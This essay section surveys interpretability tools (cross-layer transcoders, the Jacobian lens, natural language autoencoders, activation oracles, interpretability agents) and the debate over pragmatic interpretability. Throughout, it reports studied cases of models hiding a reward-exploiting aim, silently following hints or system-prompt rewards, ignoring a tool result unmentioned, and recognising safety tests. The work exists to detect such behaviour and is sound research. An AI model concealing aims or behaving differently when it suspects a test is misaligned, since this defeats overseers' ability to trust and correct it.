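Researchers can describe a model in terms of neurons or weight components, but they still have to trace the circuits made of those parts. They are also training larger dictionaries, building tools that describe a model's internal content in words without tracing a circuit, and having AI agents do more of the analysis.

### Larger dictionaries

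The most direct plan is to give transcoders more features. A larger dictionary could include features for the obscure names and disguised language that now produce many error nodes in graphs. For the 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original more often as the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) grew from 300,000 to 10 million features.

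CLTs get expensive in deep models. Suppose a model has $L$ layers and a residual stream of width $d$, and each layer has $N$ features. In per-layer transcoders, every feature has one decoder vector of $d$ numbers, which makes $LNd$ decoder weights in total. A CLT feature at layer $\ell$ needs a separate vector for its own layer and each later one, or $L-\ell+1$ vectors. The total is then

$$Nd\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(L-\ell+1) = Nd\,\frac{L(L+1)}{2} = \frac{L+1}{2}\times LNd.$$

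A CLT therefore has $(L+1)/2$ times as many decoder weights as a per-layer design with the same number of features, or 16.5 times as many in a 32-layer model. The encoders are the same size in both designs, so a CLT for that model has 8.75 times as many weights in total. If the stream has 4,096 numbers, 30 million CLT features need about two trillion decoder weights, compared with 123 billion for 30 million per-layer features.

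Researchers have applied simpler dictionaries to larger models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, an open collection of SAEs and transcoders from December 2025, covers Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Anthropic has also drawn attribution graphs with SAE features for Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses one of these graphs to study why the model ignored a tool's result. The researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, an "ends in 91" feature, which the model had computed while reading the question, outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output.

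A model's size doesn't rule out tracing, but it's unclear how much each improvement in a dictionary helps. Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs with lower reconstruction error, but it couldn't tell how a lower but nonzero error affected an SAE's usefulness. Adding features also causes more splitting, and part of an SAE's error hardly shrinks as the SAE grows. Larger dictionaries will probably help most with rare topics, but no number of MLP features can explain frozen attention.

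### The Jacobian lens

To find out what a model represents at some point in its computation, researchers don't always need to know how it arrived at that representation. The logit lens, an older tool, converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer to token scores as if it came from the last layer. This often works in late layers but gives mostly noise in earlier ones, which represent the same concepts along different directions.

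Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this difference with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the stream $h_{\ell}$ at one position affects the final stream at that position and later ones, and average the result over many texts:

$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_{\ell}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_{\ell}h_{\ell})\big).$$

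Here $t$ is the position of the change, $t'$ is the position of the effect, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the model's final stream into token scores. Sorting the scores gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later.

Averaging across texts separates a concept from its use in any one text. In an invented example, a small push along some direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 in three texts. The same push raises the score for "eight" by 0.9 in the first text, which asks about legs, doesn't affect it in the second, and lowers it by 0.3 in the third. The averages are 0.4 for "spider" and 0.2 for "eight", so the lens associates the direction mainly with "spider".

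The J-lens takes little compute because it needs no dictionary. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, but 10 texts were enough to beat the logit lens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) describes a successful replication on Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 texts. Nanda's team also made a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, using four texts and about an hour on eight H200 chips.

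One test used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens gave "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To check whether the model uses this representation, the researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model then answered 6 instead of 8.

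On 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping intermediate concepts, such as "spider", worked in earlier layers than swapping answers, such as "8", which suggests that the model represents the animal before it works out the number of legs. This makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the "spider" vector contains some of the "8" vector.

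These representations make up only a small part of the activations. On 90 two-step questions, the researchers used a separate method to find the direction for each unspoken concept, then split it into a combination of 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part held about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of cases, and this fell to 6% when the researchers held the lens part fixed. The researchers compare the lens representations to the "global workspace" in a theory of the human brain, a shared store that many separate processes can read.

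### What the lens adds to a graph

An attribution graph works backwards from one output token, so it leaves out content that doesn't affect that token. The J-lens can show such content. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried it on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in its reward system, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to hide this aim. At the start of the model's answers, "reward" and "bias" were often among the J-lens's top 25 words, even for questions like "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a normal version of the model, and the logit lens didn't show them. Nanda was very impressed, but noted that training a model to have a narrow hidden aim may make it represent that aim all the time. An aim that arises in ordinary training could be much less visible.

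The lens can also help correct feature labels. One SAE feature activated on hoaxes and April Fools' papers. A researcher might label it "technical writing", because the passages on which it was most active were about neutron capture, a conference on graph algorithms and the expansion of the universe, but its lens words included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The feature was also active on a test scenario about blackmail. When the researchers suppressed it there, the model said that the scenario was a test in 10 of 50 responses, down from 28.

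Researchers can also use lens vectors as the nodes of an attribution graph. For "(4+17)*2+7=", the graph for Sonnet 4.5 had nodes for 21, 42 and 49, in that order, as well as a node for "doubled". This suggests that the model combines "times" and "2" into one operation. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But the graph didn't show how the model added 4 and 17, and most of the influence on the answer came through nodes for content that the lens vectors don't capture. Lens vectors need no labelling, but they explain less than dictionary features do.

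### What the lens misses or gets wrong

Each lens vector stands for one token, so a concept without a one-token name is hard to find. "Prompt injection", for instance, appears as two separate words. The lens also doesn't show how concepts are related. A list that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has eight legs. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise.

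The lens also misses computation that the model does routinely. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked the model how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model had the count in both cases, but the count appeared in the lens only when the model needed it to answer a question. A J-lens would therefore probably miss mechanisms like the counting curve that explains line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

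False positives are another risk. Nanda expects some, and considers the lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. A commenter on the review tested the lens on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that sometimes followed a hint without admitting it. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this behaviour, not clearly better than the 0.690 of a method that only counts words in the transcript. But on control texts without the hidden behaviour, its score stayed close to chance, so it didn't seem to produce false evidence of concealment.

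In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version of the J-lens, called the J++ lens. Some positions in the texts produce very noisy derivatives, which distort the J-lens's average. The J++ lens groups the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate matrix for each cluster, and combines these matrices into one using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor results. The method also calculates the derivatives differently and filters out words that appear for no good reason. In Anthropic's tests, which it calls preliminary, the J++ lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens did. It still uses one matrix per layer and single-token names, so it probably won't help with concepts that have no single-token name.

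### Describing activations in sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can describe more than a list of words can. It consists of two language models. Researchers train them together so that one turns an activation into text and the other turns the text back into an activation:

1. The verbalizer receives the activation $h$ in place of a token's usual vector and writes a few short paragraphs, $z$.
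2. The reconstructor reads only this text and produces an estimate $\hat{h}$ of the activation.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the error $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$ is small, and ordinary training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

Both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. Copies alone write nonsense at first because they have never received an activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training them on summaries of the text that came before each activation, which Claude Opus 4.5 had written. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

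$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always gave the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The summaries brought the score to about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The two models could score well by developing a private code instead of producing readable explanations. To check, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

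The researchers also tested whether the content of an explanation affects behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. It usually answered with an even number and didn't mention the reward. The NLA's explanations described the model as aware that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these explanations, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation at one token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change. The edit didn't include a specific number or a new answer, so this is fairly good evidence that the explanation captured something the model was using. A similar edit to a planned rhyme, from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

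An NLA can also lead researchers to causes outside the model, which an attribution graph doesn't cover. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case, a user wrote about drinking vodka at night and the model answered in Russian. The NLA's explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker even before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

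### How explanations in words can be false

The training rewards explanations that help reconstruct an activation, whether or not they are true. If a text is about Korean royal records, an explanation that names a king the text never mentions may still help the reconstructor arrive at "Korean history". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false details of this kind, and further training didn't reduce them. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than specific ones, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

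Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model believes that way. Removing a true claim from an explanation tended to harm the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it may infer something plausible that the original model never represented. The accuracy figures for themes don't show how often this happens.

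Another limitation is that the NLAs Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated read only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and each explanation covers only one token. A critical post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a particular statement in an explanation. For an SAE feature, by contrast, researchers can at least calculate which directions in the activation made it active.

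Activation oracles, which Anthropic's researchers presented in December 2025, are language models that answer questions about an activation. Researchers train them on activations paired with questions whose answers they already know, for instance from the system prompt. Also training them to reconstruct the surrounding text improves their answers. A user can then ask about one specific thing, which is more convenient than searching a long description or hoping that a graph contains the right feature.

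Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose true answers they can obtain, so its answers about hidden beliefs depend on how well it generalizes from more ordinary questions. It may generalize poorly. The commenter who tested the J-lens had also trained several models to put activations into words, and these models gave the same output every time on inputs that differed from their training data. An NLA doesn't need known answers because it learns from reconstruction, but this also means its main training doesn't directly reward true statements.

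### Handing the analysis to AI agents

A J-lens gives a list of words for every layer and token, and an NLA can write several paragraphs about each token. Nobody can read all of this output for a long transcript. Language models already write most feature labels, and Goodfire has used agents to run experiments on individual neurons. The next step is for an agent to choose where to look, form a hypothesis and judge the evidence.

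Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested part of this process. They gave an agent six transcripts from Opus 4.6 and 18 claims about what the model had represented, for example that it had planned a rhyme in advance. The agent could request readouts at any token and had to decide whether each claim was true. Another language model then graded the agent's work out of ten, with half the points for the right verdict and half for the quality of the evidence.

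With the J-lens, the agent did about as well as with an NLA on four of the six transcripts, but much worse on the other two. On the message about vodka, it scored 6.0 with the J-lens and 9.9 with the NLA, because no words related to Russia appeared in the lens before "vodka". On the request for an odd number, the scores were 4.5 and 10.0. The agent found the word "reward" but couldn't tell whether the model suspected a test. The comparison favours the NLA, because the researchers took the correct answers from an earlier study that had used NLAs. If the NLA had invented something in that study, the agent could have lost points for a correct answer.

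In a separate test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents investigate the model whose hidden aim was to please its reward system. Agents with an NLA found the cause more often than those with other tools, and could find it without seeing the data that created the problem.

Researchers use several checks to catch the agents' mistakes. Agents with the J-lens had to quote readouts word for word, so that someone could compare the quotes with the originals. Researchers also instructed these agents to trust an idea more when it appeared in several layers or at neighbouring tokens. Two researchers checked an automated grader that looks for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. They graded 186 NLA explanations by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time.

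That level of agreement may not be enough for rare events. In one collection, an NLA-based system flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. If the system wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the positions, about 94 of the 198 flags would be wrong. A simple J-lens score ranked a flagged position above an unflagged one about 85% of the time, which gives the flags some support. But Nanda notes that both methods rely on how the model represents words, so they could share some errors.

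Automation also speeds up the development of tools. Nanda's team gave a coding agent the J-lens paper, and the agent reproduced the method fairly well, though Nanda recommends checking its work against the tests in the paper. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) sets out a research agenda for a more ambitious system, which would let experts in a field such as medicine ask about a model's behaviour, get explanations in their own terms, and order specific corrections. Nobody has yet shown that such a system works.

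The tests so far show that agents can find and interpret evidence from existing tools, but not that they can trace a complicated circuit and establish that the original model uses it. An agent could run far more interventions than a person can, but it would still need one that distinguishes the right explanation from other plausible ones.

### Useful tools or full explanations

Some of this work reflects a change in researchers' goals. Around the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls proxy tasks, concrete tests in which success would be good evidence of progress towards the larger goal.

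The team gives two main reasons. One is that AI is advancing quickly, which creates new problems and opportunities. The other is that partial understanding has proved useful in the field so far, while near-complete explanations still seem far away. The team also found it easy to fool itself without practical tests, and says it learned more about SAEs by comparing them with ordinary probes than by measuring their reconstruction error. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* therefore recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the chain of thought, and developing complex ones only when those fail.

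The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on some safety tests but had become good at recognising them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. This gave a more realistic result without anyone having to explain how the model recognised the tests. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the team's change of direction, Nanda (2025) used the same example to argue that simple steering can do better than more complex methods. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said he no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

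Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a related reason for developing tools that produce text. It says that SAEs and attribution graphs have taught the company a great deal but "don't speak for themselves", because experts still have to interpret their complicated output. Anthropic still uses these older tools alongside the new ones. In the case of the rigged tool, an NLA suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and the researchers then drew the attribution graph to check.

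Critics of the pragmatic approach think its tests reward the wrong work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability research is expensive and must compete with simpler methods that never look inside the model, so the projects that survive are those that score well, whether or not they explain anything. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that their uses are nearly impossible to know in advance. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them.

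Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that curiosity also drove much of the AI research that created the risks. The Google DeepMind team accepts exploratory work, but recommends limiting the time spent on it and testing the results on a practical task. The team doesn't think ambitious reverse-engineering should stop, and can't rule out that it would succeed with more time and investment.

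The limits of the new tools are a reason to continue this research. Nanda distinguishes finding the variables a model uses from finding the algorithm that computes them, and says the J-lens mainly finds the variables. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that monitoring with their lens would be enough to catch a misaligned model. A harmful behaviour that training reinforced often enough could become as automatic as breaking a line of text, and the lens might then show nothing unusual. Finding such a behaviour in the model's internals would require a tool that doesn't depend on the model being ready to put it into words.
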